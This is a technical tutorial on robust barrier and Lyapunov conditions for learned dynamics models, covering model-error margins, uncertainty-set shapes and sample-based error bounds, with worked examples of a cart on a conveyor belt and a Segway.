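# Robust barrier and Lyapunov conditions for learned dynamics models with error bounds

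## Barrier and Lyapunov conditions, and what an inaccurate model does to them

In control theory, a certificate is a function used to prove a property of every trajectory of a system without computing them. The two best-known kinds are barrier functions and Lyapunov functions. A barrier function shows that a system that starts in a safe set stays there, as when a drone keeps clear of the walls. A Lyapunov function shows that the system settles at a target state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. Lyapunov's theorems are more than a century old. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the history of barrier functions from a theorem of the 1940s, through the "barrier certificates" of the 2000s, to the form that robotics researchers use now.

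Both kinds of proof need equations for how the system moves. Engineers have traditionally derived these from physics and now often fit them to data, using neural networks or other regression methods. Fitted equations are always somewhat wrong, so a certificate that holds for them may not hold for the real system. The usual fix is to bound the error and require the certificate to hold for every system within that bound.

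### States, inputs and safe sets

The state x collects the quantities that suffice to predict the system's motion. For a Segway, the two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle, it holds the horizontal position, the speed, the pitch angle and the pitch rate. The input u is whatever the controller can set directly, here the voltage to the motor. The dynamics f give the rate of change of the state:

ẋ = f(x, u)

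Most of the theory assumes control-affine dynamics, f(x, u) = f₀(x) + g(x)u. The state x can enter in any way, but the input u enters linearly, so doubling u doubles its contribution to ẋ. A controller, or policy, maps each state to an input.

Let h be a function that is non-negative exactly on the safe set C. C must be forward invariant, which means that no trajectory that starts inside C ever leaves it. C is therefore usually smaller than the set of all states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. C has to exclude such states. Forward invariance is a property of a system whose controller is already fixed. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from control invariance, which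 only requires that some choice of inputs could keep the state inside C.

### The barrier condition

Checking invariance directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories for all time. Mitio Nagumo's theorem from the 1940s replaces this with a check at each point on the edge of C. If the gradient ∇h does not vanish on the edge, then C is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every edge point, where ḣ = ⟨∇h(x), f(x, u)⟩ is the rate at which h changes as the system moves.

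A condition on the edge alone gives a controller no guidance until it gets there. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere does give guidance, but it forbids the system from ever moving closer to the edge than it already is, and a car under such a rule could never close up on the car ahead. The definition that Ames and colleagues survey lets h fall, and restricts how fast it may fall as it nears zero:

⟨∇h(x), f(x, u)⟩ + γh(x) ≥ 0, with γ > 0

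(They allow any increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of γh; the linear choice is the simplest.) The proof of safety takes two lines:

d/dt [e^(γt) h(x(t))] = e^(γt) (ḣ + γh) ≥ 0

and therefore h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt) h(x(0))

If the condition holds and h starts non-negative, h stays non-negative, so the state can approach the edge of C but cannot cross it. A large decay rate γ lets the system approach quickly and slow down late, while a small γ slows it long before the edge. h is a control barrier function if at every state some allowed input satisfies the condition. The condition is also no stricter than necessary, since Ames and colleagues report that whenever some controller keeps a closed and bounded C safe, h satisfies the general form of the condition on C.

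### The Lyapunov condition

Put the target state at the origin. A Lyapunov function V is zero there and positive everywhere else, and it must shrink along every trajectory:

⟨∇V(x), f(x, u)⟩ + cV(x) ≤ 0, with c > 0

The argument is the same with the signs turned round:

d/dt [e^(ct) V(x(t))] = e^(ct) (V̇ + cV) ≤ 0

and therefore V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−ct) V(x(0))

If V grows with distance from the target, the state must move towards it as V shrinks. For example, with V = ‖x‖², the distance satisfies ‖x(t)‖ ≤ e^(−ct/2) ‖x(0)‖.

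In practice the condition holds only on part of the state space, so one also wants to know which starting points lead to the target. A set of such points is called a region of attraction. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) finds one in the standard way, by taking all states where V is below some level. This sublevel set must be bounded and lie wholly inside the part of the state space where the condition holds. A trajectory that starts in the set then cannot leave it, because V never rises, and the condition ensures that the trajectory reaches the target.

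A sublevel set that contains no failure states is therefore also a safe set. Safety and stability are still different properties, as Hsu and colleagues point out. A car lapping a track can be safe without ever settling anywhere, and a pendulum can settle upright after hitting something on the way.

### Discrete time

Many learned models predict the next state x⁺ from the current state and input, and give no rate of change. The conditions then become

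h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − c) V(x), with 0 < c < 1

Applying the barrier and Lyapunov conditions t times gives h(x_t) ≥ (1 − γ)^t h(x₀) and V(x_t) ≤ (1 − c)^t V(x₀). At γ = 1 the barrier condition only requires the next state to be safe. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the same constant to tune its filter, where a value of 1 gives only an invariance check and values near zero give a filter that intervenes early. Hsu and colleagues caution that in discrete time the check covers only the sampled instants, so the motion between them needs a separate argument.

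### The safety filter

Whoever designs a controller for a task (follow this route, track this speed) would rather not rebuild it around a safety proof. A safety filter takes over that part. It watches the input that the task controller proposes and alters it only when it has to. With a control barrier function the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_nom(x)‖² over the allowed inputs u, subject to ⟨∇h(x), f(x, u)⟩ + γh(x) ≥ 0

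where u_nom is the proposed input. With control-affine dynamics the constraint is linear in u, which makes this a quadratic program (QP). Nguyen and Sreenath (2020), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic Robotics*, put the solving time for such problems at under a millisecond. Wang and colleagues contrast this with filters that do nothing until the state reaches the edge and then hand over to a fallback controller. Those interfere less in principle, but they can chatter when the task controller keeps pushing at the edge.

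With one constraint and no limits on the input, the filter leaves the proposed input unchanged if it satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the filter moves the input the shortest distance that satisfies the condition, which then holds with equality. An active filter therefore leaves no margin, which is harmless when the model is exact.

### What model error does

Write the true dynamics as the learned model plus an error, f(x, u) = f̂(x, u) + ε(x, u). The rates of change split in the same way:

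ḣ = ⟨∇h, f̂⟩ + ⟨∇h, ε⟩

V̇ = ⟨∇V, f̂⟩ + ⟨∇V, ε⟩

The engineer can compute the first term of each sum but does not know the second. A filter that uses f̂ in place of f makes ⟨∇h, f̂⟩ + γh equal to zero whenever it is active, so on the real system ḣ + γh = ⟨∇h, ε⟩. If the error has even a slight component pointing out of the safe set, the true condition fails.

Suppose a cart must not cross a line on the floor. Let x be its distance from the line in metres, let h = x and γ = 1, and suppose the learned model is ẋ = u, so the input is the cart's velocity. The floor slopes slightly, and the true dynamics are ẋ = u − 0.2. The task controller drives towards the line as fast as it can, and the filter limits it to u = −x. Under the model, the cart keeps slowing and never reaches the line. The real cart, released one metre away, follows x(t) = 1.2e^(−t) − 0.2. It crosses the line after about 1.8 seconds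 and settles 20 centimetres beyond it.

The error is harmful at the edge because the term γh leaves some margin everywhere else. Half a metre from the edge, the cart is moving at 0.7 metres per second where the condition allows 0.5. That violates the condition for γ = 1 but would satisfy it for γ = 2, so the error has only made the filter more permissive than its designer intended. At the edge, h is zero, so no choice of γ helps and Nagumo's requirement applies in full. The method in *Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression* (2022) uses this structure by building the learned correction to ḣ from functions of h, so that the correction vanishes at the edge.

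The distance the cart can go past the line is bounded. If the error can lower ḣ by at most d, then ḣ ≥ −γh − d, and a trajectory that starts in C never takes h below −d/γ, provided the filter also enforces its condition slightly outside C. For the cart, d/γ is exactly the 0.2 metres. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) establishes a similar result, in which a disturbed system stays within an enlarged version of the safe set. An overshoot of 20 centimetres may not matter if the line marks a preferred stopping place, but it is serious if the line is the edge of a platform.

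Model error also weakens Lyapunov conditions near the target, for a similar reason. With V = ‖x‖² and an error of size at most r, the best guarantee is V̇ ≤ −c‖x‖² + 2r‖x‖, a bound that is negative only when ‖x‖ > 2r/c. This guarantees that the system approaches a ball of radius 2r/c around the target, but not that it gets any closer. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of an inverted pendulum, using a cubic polynomial fitted to its dynamics as the model. The controller that ignored the model error failed to stabilise the pendulum.

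Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019) showed the barrier version on a Segway in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*. Their h was nonnegative when the pitch angle and pitch rate were within an ellipse. In simulation, they changed the vehicle's mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% without updating the filter's model, and h dropped below zero twice in the run they plot. A physical Segway also exceeded its pitch-rate limit when the filter relied on the model alone. They then trained small neural networks to predict the part of ḣ missing from the model, using data from ten simulated experiments and three hardware experiments. With this correction, h stayed positive in both settings.

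These results are encouraging, but they come from a few runs and carry no guarantee, because the networks have errors too. Taylor and colleagues say that safety degrades with whatever error remains in the estimate. *Neural Barriers* (2026), whose method learns the residual dynamics while the robot is running, also acknowledges that prediction errors may lead to safety violations. Better learning makes ⟨∇h, ε⟩ smaller, but a proof needs an upper bound on it.

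### What an error bound has to do

That number is the error bound r, or r(x, u) if it varies with state and input. Methods for obtaining it include Lipschitz constants, Gaussian processes and conformal prediction. The filter adds a margin to its condition to cover errors up to that size. Whether this works depends on three requirements.

The error bound must be true. The largest error measured at a thousand points may be smaller than the model's largest error overall. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say that data-driven estimates are often heuristic and too low.

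The error bound must also be small enough that the controller can still do its task. With a margin r, the cart's filter requires u ≥ r − x, and the real cart then stops at x = r − 0.2. A bound of 0.2 stops it exactly on the line, and a bound of 0.8 stops it 60 centimetres short. If the motor cannot exceed one metre per second, the filter's problem has no solution at the line for any bound above 1. Hsu and colleagues observe that finding some safe set is rarely difficult, since a robot that never moves is safe. They recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe enough gap to merge.

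The bound must also hold where the controller actually takes the system. The proofs above only use the error along the trajectory, so a bound that fails at states and inputs that never occur does no harm. But the margin changes the controller, and the controller determines which states and inputs occur. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a small example where the bound fails for this reason. The safe states are x ≥ 0, the model is ẋ = u, and the true system is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so the model has the wrong sign for the input's effect. They start x between 0 and 1 and gather data under the constant input u = −0.3, which pushes the real x upwards, so every run is safe. In 90% of two-second runs, the error stays below about 1.34. With 1.34 as the margin and γ = 0.5, the filter applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x. This input is positive, so it would raise x in the model, but it drives the real x down through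 zero. Near x = 0 the error is about twice the bound, and every filtered run becomes unsafe.

### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

A worst-case guarantee ensures safety for every error within the stated bound, even if an adversary chooses the sequence of errors. A probabilistic guarantee ensures safety with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ, when the errors or the data follow a given distribution. Hsu and colleagues point out that with a positive δ the system may fail even if every modelling assumption is correct. They consider this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, where the rare events that a probabilistic guarantee can miss are often fatal.

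The probability in a probabilistic guarantee may apply to a single control step, to a whole run, or to nested events. A per-step guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. A controller running at 100 steps per second with an independent 0.1% chance of failure at each step has less than a 1% chance of running for a minute without failing. The maze experiment of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues uses a nested guarantee, where the aim is 95% confidence in the calibration data and, given good data, at least a 90% chance that the error on a new run stays within the bound.

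Worst-case guarantees are also conditional. Hsu and colleagues object to the idea that safety proofs claim "absolute safety"; a proof establishes the circumstances under which a particular kind of failure will not happen. For a learned model, those circumstances include the error bound being true. If it is false, the guarantee no longer applies, and there is no δ to indicate how often to expect problems.

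## Writing a condition that holds for every model in the uncertainty set

A controller must choose its input without knowing which system in the uncertainty set is the real one, so a robust condition requires a single input that works for all of them. Suppose for now that we have an error bound r such that ‖ε(x, u)‖ ≤ r at every state and input of interest, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The uncertainty set then contains every system whose rate of change lies within r of f̂(x, u).

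### The margin for a ball of errors

The engineer does not know the term ⟨∇h, ε⟩ in ḣ, but can limit the damage it does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths, so

⟨∇h, ε⟩ ≥ −‖∇h‖ ‖ε‖ ≥ −‖∇h‖ r

The robust barrier condition makes the learned model satisfy the ordinary condition with that much to spare:

⟨∇h(x), f̂(x, u)⟩ + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r

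On the true system, ḣ + γh equals the left-hand side plus ⟨∇h, ε⟩, which is at least ‖∇h‖r − ‖∇h‖r = 0. The true system therefore satisfies the ordinary barrier condition, and the proof for an exact model applies unchanged. The Lyapunov version turns the signs round:

⟨∇V(x), f̂(x, u)⟩ + cV(x) ≤ −‖∇V(x)‖ r

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call h a robust control barrier function if every state in a region around the safe set has an allowed input that satisfies the first inequality. They define a robust control Lyapunov function the same way, using the second inequality. Their safety proof also assumes a continuous controller and a closed and bounded safe set, which together ensure that the trajectory exists for the whole run.

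The Cauchy–Schwarz step is tight when the uncertainty set is a ball. The ball contains an error of length r that points directly against ∇h, and for that error both inequalities above become equalities, so any smaller margin would fail. The condition is conservative when the real error is shorter than r or points in a less harmful direction.

### A cart on a moving belt

Take a cart on a conveyor belt. Let x be its position in metres, measured to the right from the middle of a two-metre safe stretch. The learned model is f̂(x, u) = 0.5 + u, where 0.5 metres per second is the speed of the belt and u is the speed that the motor adds, with |u| ≤ 1. Let h = 1 − x² and γ = 1, so ∇h = −2x. To the right of the middle, the robust condition becomes

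u ≤ (1 − x²)/(2x) − 0.5 − r

At x = 0.8, a filter with no margin allows inputs up to u = −0.275. With r = 0.2, the limit is −0.475. If the belt runs at 0.7 metres per second, an input of −0.475 moves the cart right at 0.225 metres per second, the maximum speed the true barrier condition allows. If the belt runs at 0.3, the same input moves the cart left at 0.175. The cart could safely have kept moving right in that case, but the filter has to allow for the faster belt.

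The fraction (1 − x²)/(2x) falls as x grows and reaches zero at x = 1, so the right-hand edge sets the strictest limit, u ≤ −0.5 − r. The motor cannot go below −1, so the filter can certify the whole interval only if r ≤ 0.5. At the left-hand edge, r can be as large as 1.5 because the belt carries the cart away from that edge. Shrinking the interval does not help if r is constant, because a belt that may run faster than the motor is just as dangerous at x = 0.5 as at x = 1. It can help if r is smaller in some places than in others.

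### Discrete time

When the model predicts the next state, ε is the error in that prediction and r has the units of the state itself. An error of 0.2 metres per second over a step of 0.01 seconds becomes roughly 0.002 metres. The error moves the next state by at most r, which changes h by at most L_h r, where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write the two conditions as

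h(f̂(x, u)) − L_h r ≥ (1 − γ) h(x)

V(f̂(x, u)) + L_V r ≤ (1 − c) V(x)

These conditions contain no gradients, so h may have corners, for example when it is the smallest of several distances. The proof also does not require a continuous controller. The constant L_h must hold on a region that contains every point within r of any predicted state, because the real next state may be any of those points.

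Using a single Lipschitz constant can make the margin much larger than necessary. Suppose the belt model predicts that the next position is 0.5 and the prediction error is at most 0.1. The worst next position is 0.6, where h is 0.64 instead of the predicted 0.75, so the exact margin is 0.11. On the interval |x| ≤ 1.1, the Lipschitz constant of h is 2.2, which gives a margin of 0.22. Computing the constant only between 0.4 and 0.6 gives 1.2 and a margin of 0.12, which is close to the exact value, but the filter must recompute the constant for every input it considers.

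### Boxes, ellipsoids and polytopes

Not every error bound describes a ball. For an uncertainty set E of any shape, the barrier condition holds for every member exactly when the left-hand side of the robust condition is at least

m(x, u) = the largest value of −⟨∇h(x), ε⟩ over all ε in E

The Lyapunov margin is the largest value of ⟨∇V, ε⟩. For common shapes there is a formula or a small optimisation problem.

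| Uncertainty set | Errors in the set | Exact margin for h |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | ‖ε‖ ≤ r | ‖∇h‖ r |
| Box | −rᵢ ≤ εᵢ ≤ rᵢ for each component i | sum over i of rᵢ times the absolute value of ∂h/∂xᵢ |
| Ellipsoid | εᵀP⁻¹ε ≤ 1 | √(∇hᵀP∇h) |
| Polytope | Aε ≤ b | smallest bᵀμ with μ ≥ 0 and Aᵀμ = −∇h |

In a box, the worst error takes the harmful sign in each component separately, which gives the sum. An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, so Cauchy–Schwarz applies after undoing the stretch. The polytope formula comes from linear-programming duality. If μ ≥ 0 and Aᵀμ = −∇h, then for every error in the set

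−⟨∇h, ε⟩ = μᵀAε ≤ μᵀb

Any such μ therefore gives a valid margin, and the best one gives the exact margin. A filter can optimize over μ and u together. The constraints stay linear, so the problem is still a quadratic program.

*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) applies this step to a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The paper writes ε as a known function of the state and input multiplied by six unknown constants, rather than bounding it directly. The constants account for drag, gravity, mass, inertia and an unwanted turning moment from the thrust. An estimator tracks them during flight and supplies an upper limit on the error in each, so the set of possible parameter errors is a box that shrinks as informative data arrive. The true drone was about 59% heavier than the model. A filter that used the original model with no margin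 intervened too late and let the drone drop below its minimum height, while the robust filter kept it in the safe set. Because the comparison filter lacked both the online estimates and the margin, the simulation does not show how much each contributed. The shrinking limits also depend on the six constants explaining all of the model error.

### Why the shape of the set matters

Suppose ∇h = (1, 0), and the error is at most 0.05 in the first component and 0.5 in the second. These bounds form a box, which needs a margin of 0.05 because errors in the second component do not change h. The smallest ball that contains the box has a radius of about 0.50 and needs a margin of the same size. This is ten times the box's margin, even though the data and the model are the same. The smallest ellipse that contains the box needs a margin of about 0.07.

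In robotics, engineers often know some components of the dynamics exactly. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (Das, Wei and Burdick, 2023) gives an example from adaptive cruise control. The state consists of the car's speed v and its distance D to the car ahead, and h = D − τv requires a time gap of τ seconds. Errors in mass and drag affect the acceleration but not the rate at which the distance changes, which is the difference between the two speeds. With τ = 1 and an acceleration error of at most r, the exact margin is r, whereas a ball of radius r in both components gives 1.41r. The dangerous member of the set also changes with the input. Das and colleagues point out that a car lighter than its model can violate the condition while accelerating, whereas a heavier car is the dangerous one under braking.

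A ball has another weakness when the components of the state have different units. Its radius combines, say, metres per second with radians per second squared, so switching from radians to degrees changes the margin. Weighting the components removes the problem and turns the ball into an ellipsoid.

Boxes can also be overly conservative. If the data support only a bound on the length of ε, putting a box around the ball enlarges the worst-case margin by a factor of √n in n dimensions, or about 3.5 for a drone with twelve state variables. It is therefore sensible to give the uncertainty set the same shape as the error bound.

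### Barrier functions that are uncertain or do not involve the input

Sometimes the safe set is uncertain as well as the dynamics. The robots considered by Long, Dhiman and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints*, estimate h from noisy measurements of obstacles while they move. Long and colleagues assume bounds on the errors in h and in its gradient as well as in the dynamics. Write e for the first bound and e′ for the second, and let h now stand for the estimate. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to each product gives a margin of

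‖∇h‖ r + e′‖f̂‖ + e′r + γe

The term e′‖f̂‖ grows with the robot's speed. If the estimate of which way the nearest wall faces is uncertain, the robot needs a larger margin when it moves faster, even if its dynamics model is perfect.

Another complication arises when the input does not appear in ḣ. Suppose a cart has position p and velocity v, its motor sets the acceleration u, and h = p. Then ḣ = v, which u cannot change immediately. The standard remedy, which Das and colleagues use, is to define φ = ḣ + αh for some α > 0 and impose a barrier condition on φ. If h starts non-negative and φ stays non-negative, h stays non-negative. The derivative of φ contains u, so the filter can act on it.

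The margin the filter needs depends on where the error enters. If the model gets the acceleration wrong by at most r, the error first appears in φ̇, alongside the input, and the filter adds a margin of r. Das and colleagues call this matched uncertainty. If the error affects the velocity directly, as when a belt of uncertain speed carries the cart, it appears in ḣ, before the input does. The filter then cannot compute φ and must use its worst-case value, v − r + αp. The derivative of that expression contains the error multiplied by α, so the filter needs a second margin of αr.

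### What holds without a margin

A filter with no margin still limits how far the state can leave the safe set, and that limit shrinks to zero as the model error does. Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety. When the cart on the belt is right of the middle, a filter with r set to zero allows it a modelled velocity of at most (1 − x²)/(2x). If the belt really runs 0.2 metres per second faster than modelled, the cart stops where (1 − x²)/(2x) = −0.2, which is at x = 0.2 + √1.04, or about 22 centimetres past the edge. This assumes that the filter keeps enforcing its condition outside the safe set and that the motor can hold the cart there, which takes u = −0.7.

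Raising γ reduces the drift, at the price of a faster approach to the edge. For γ = 5 the cart stops at 1.04.

Giving the filter a smaller set to protect can turn this guarantee into strict safety. With h = 0.6 − x² and γ = 1, the filter protects the set within 0.77 metres of the middle, and an unmodelled 0.2 metres per second pushes the cart to exactly x = 1. In terms of the original h, this filter applies a constant margin of 0.4. The exact margin is 0.4|x|, so the constant margin is equal to it at the edge and stricter everywhere else. At x = 0.8, the constant margin requires u ≤ −0.525, while the exact margin requires only u ≤ −0.475.

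Going the other way, the margin can be smaller than the exact value inside the set, because safety only needs the full amount at the edge. Long and colleagues mention a tunable form of input-to-state safety, due to other researchers, that aims to reduce conservatism. A simple way to get such an effect is to multiply the margin by e^(−λh), with λ > 0. This factor equals one at the edge and shrinks towards the middle. Since 1 − e^(−λh) ≤ λh inside the set, the true system then satisfies

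ḣ ≥ −(γ + λ‖∇h‖r) h

This is an ordinary barrier condition with a larger decay rate. With λ = 1, the cart at x = 0.8 may use inputs up to about −0.41, and the effective decay rate there is at most 1.32. The cart is still safe for every belt speed in the set, but it may approach the edge faster than γ = 1 would allow.

### The Lyapunov condition near the target

With a constant error bound, a barrier condition can work everywhere if the motor is strong enough, but the Lyapunov condition cannot. Let the target be the middle of the belt and V = x². The robust condition requires the model's velocity to be at most −r just to the right of the middle and at least +r just to the left. With r = 0.2, the input must jump from −0.7 to −0.3 as the cart crosses the middle from right to left.

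The problem persists in higher dimensions. For any direction, there are points arbitrarily close to the target where ∇V points that way, and at each of them the model's velocity must have a component of at least r opposite to ∇V. If f̂ and the controller are continuous, the velocity at the target must then have a component of at least r in every direction, which is impossible. The stability theorem of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assumes both a continuous controller and the robust condition on a region that contains the target, and these assumptions contradict each other for any r > 0.

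In discrete time, even a discontinuous controller cannot satisfy the condition at the target. V is zero there, so the right-hand side is zero, while the left-hand side is at least L_V r. With V = ‖x‖, a controller that the model predicts will reach the target exactly in one step satisfies the condition only where ‖x‖ ≥ r/(1 − c).

Their pendulum simulations still succeeded. With a margin of about 0.53, all 100 evaluation runs met the theorem's bound on the distance to the target, compared with 36% of runs with no margin. But the runs lasted five seconds and the decay rate was 0.5, so the underlying bound on V falls only to e^(−2.5), about 8% of its starting value. A run can therefore meet the distance bound without getting very close to the upright position, where the condition breaks down.

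There are several ways to deal with this, and they suit different systems.

The designer requires the condition only outside a small region around the target. For the cart, the continuous controller u = −0.5 − 2.5x satisfies the robust condition with c = 1 and r = 0.2 whenever the cart is at least 0.1 metres from the middle. More than 0.2 metres to the right of the middle, the formula exceeds the motor's limit, but holding the motor at u = −1 still satisfies the condition out to 0.6 metres. From anywhere within 0.6 metres, the cart moves to within 0.1 metres of the middle and stays there. A higher gain shrinks the excluded region but makes the controller behave more like a switch.

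**Using a bound that vanishes at the target.** If ‖ε‖ ≤ k‖x‖ near the target and V = ‖x‖², the margin is at most 2kV, so the robust condition follows from an ordinary Lyapunov condition with decay rate c + 2k in place of c. Such a bound requires the model to be exact at the target. An upright pendulum is known from physics to stay still at zero torque, so the engineer can build the model to do the same, for instance by fitting the part that does not multiply u with a polynomial that has no constant term. The controller's torque must also go to zero at the target, or errors in the effect of the input will remain. This approach fails for the cart because nobody knows the exact speed of the belt.

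**Accepting convergence to a neighbourhood.** A controller with no margin still brings the state towards the ball of radius 2r/c derived earlier, which is 0.4 metres for the cart with c = 1. Nguyen and Sreenath regard the remaining error as the main disadvantage of controllers designed for this kind of guarantee, called input-to-state stability. They contrast these controllers with sliding-mode control, which can remove the error entirely by switching the input abruptly, but makes the system chatter. The jump from −0.7 to −0.3 in the cart's input is such a switch. Nguyen and Sreenath's program adds a heavily penalised slack variable to the Lyapunov condition, so that a solution still exists when the condition conflicts with other constraints. They warn that the system can lose stability when the condition is relaxed, and they derive extra requirements that prevent this.

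### Learning only the part of the error that changes h

Only the component of ε along ∇h affects the barrier condition. For control-affine dynamics this component has a simple form,

⟨∇h, ε⟩ = b(x) + a(x)ᵀu

where b comes from the error in f₀ and a from the error in g. With n state variables and m inputs, a full model of the error has n(m + 1) unknown functions, whereas this projection has m + 1. For the Segway, with four state variables and one input, that is eight functions against two. Taylor and colleagues trained their Segway networks on the projection. Kumar, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProBF*, learn the same two quantities with Gaussian processes and use the predicted uncertainty to set the margin. They argue that a neural network applies a poor prediction with the same confidence as a good one. In their Segway and quadrotor simulations, the Gaussian-process version had significantly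 fewer safety violations than the neural network. The probability in their condition applies to one state at a time, not to a whole run.

Projecting the error also avoids having to choose a shape for the uncertainty set. In the example with ∇h = (1, 0), 0.05 bounds the projected error directly, and there is no need to model the second component.

However, each time step of training data gives only one number, the measured ḣ minus the model's prediction, which is the sum b + aᵀu. Data that contain only one input value cannot separate the two terms. For the earlier system ẋ = −(1 + x)u, with the model ẋ = u and the safe set x ≥ 0, the projected error under the constant input u = −0.3 is 0.6 + 0.3x. Setting b = 0.6 + 0.3x and a = 0 fits every data point perfectly. At x = 0, a filter that uses this fit predicts ẋ = 1.1 for the input u = 0.5 and allows it, but the real system moves at −0.5, out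 of the safe set. Kumar and colleagues reduce this risk with a Gaussian process that treats a and b as separate unknown functions and multiplies a by the input. Its uncertainty can therefore stay large for inputs unlike those in the data, if its prior allows for a sizeable a.

The main drawback of the projection is that it is specific to one h. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulate a robot in a maze with 17 round obstacles, each with its own barrier function. The robot has two state variables and two inputs, so a full error model needs six functions, while separate projections need 51. Moving an obstacle would mean learning its projection again. Projections are also awkward when h is a neural network in training, since every update to h changes the quantity to learn. Some filters also need to predict whole trajectories, which a model of ḣ alone cannot do. For example, the drone filter of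 Daş and colleagues continually simulates what would happen if it switched to a backup controller.

A compromise is to learn the full dynamics once, then find one scalar bound on the model's projected error ⟨∇h, ε⟩ for each barrier function h. The engineer can reuse the same recorded runs for every new obstacle by computing ⟨∇h, ε⟩ at the recorded states and inputs. In discrete time, the corresponding quantity is h(x⁺) − h(f̂(x, u)), the error in the predicted value of h, and bounding it directly avoids the need for the Lipschitz constant L_h.

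## Bounding the model error with sampled residuals and Lipschitz constants

The robust condition requires a valid bound r on the model error. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes its stability guarantee as "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself" and treats finding that bound as a separate problem. The simplest approach is to keep some data out of training, compute the model's error at each held-out point, and use the largest error as r.

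### The largest held-out residual

The residual at a state-input pair z = (x, u) is the model error ε(z). The largest residual at a finite set of points is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, but the robust condition needs an upper bound.

Suppose the model of the conveyor belt is exact except over a worn patch four centimetres wide, where the belt runs up to 0.2 metres per second too fast. Fifty measurements at random positions along the two-metre stretch all miss the patch with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The largest residual is then zero and the filter adds no margin. A few hundred more measurements would find the patch, but taking more measurements helps less with every extra dimension. If z has four components and the faulty region spans 2% of the range of each, a million random points miss it about 85% of the time.

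Statistics of recent residuals have the same weakness. In *Model-Free Based Computations of Recursive Control Barrier Function*, Michel, de Castro and colleagues (2026) fit a very simple model to a car's behaviour while it drives, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the residual over a sliding window. One of their three error bounds is |μ| + κσ, with κ chosen by the designer. This bound summarises past errors, so a slope that the car reaches one step later can cause a larger error, although they call this kind of bound worst-case.

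Residuals at randomly drawn held-out points can be used to estimate how often the residual at a new point will exceed the largest one observed, and conformal prediction makes this precise. Bounding the error at every point requires an assumption about how the error varies between samples.

### The nearest-sample bound

The usual assumption is that the dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant. Let K_f and K_f̂ be Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and the learned model with respect to z. Let η be the largest residual at any sample, and let ρ be a distance such that every point of the region lies within ρ of a sample. For a new point z with nearest sample z_i, Zhou and colleagues split the error into three parts:

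f(z) − f̂(z) = [f(z) − f(z_i)] + [f(z_i) − f̂(z_i)] + [f̂(z_i) − f̂(z)]

The true dynamics change by at most K_f ρ between the two points, the residual at the sample is at most η, and the model changes by at most K_f̂ ρ. Therefore

‖ε(z)‖ ≤ (K_f + K_f̂) ρ + η

On the worn belt, the speed rises by 0.2 over two centimetres, so K_f = 10 with respect to position, while the model's speed does not depend on position. With measurements every four centimetres, every position is within two centimetres of a sample. Even if every measured residual is zero, the bound is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, which is exactly the error at the centre of a patch between two measurements.

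With K_f = K_f̂ = 2, ρ = 0.01 and η = 0.005, the bound is 0.045. The distance term contributes 0.04 of this, so fitting the samples more closely would barely reduce the bound.

The distance ρ has to be the largest distance from any state to its nearest sample, not a typical one. Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples to learn an oscillator with two state variables on a square of side 3. If those samples formed an even grid, every state would be within about 0.0007 of a sample. They drew the samples independently at random, which typically makes the largest distance more than three times as long.

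The looseness of the bound in their inverted pendulum example comes mostly from the network's Lipschitz constant. They report K_f < 33.2, K_f̂ = 633.8, ρ = 0.00005 and η = 0.005, which give a bound of about 0.038, and K_f̂ accounts for 0.032 of that. The value 33.2 comes from differentiating the true pendulum equation, which is possible in a simulation. For an unknown system, finding K_f is a separate problem, which a later section covers.

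### What it costs to cover the region

In a grid with spacing s in d dimensions, where d counts both state variables and inputs, the centre of each cell is s√d/2 from the nearest grid point. Reducing that distance to ρ = 0.01 on [−1, 1]^d takes (100√d)^d points. The last column assumes a robot that records 1,000 samples per second and never visits the same grid point twice.

| Dimensions d | Grid points for ρ = 0.01 | Recording time |
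|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 5.2 million | 87 minutes |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 19 days |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 6,800 years |
| 8 | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 billion years |

Each sample covers a ball of radius 0.01, so by volume alone, four dimensions need at least 320 million samples, however they are placed. Halving ρ multiplies the number of samples by 2^d. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) aims to use fewer samples, but states that its requirement also grows exponentially with dimension.

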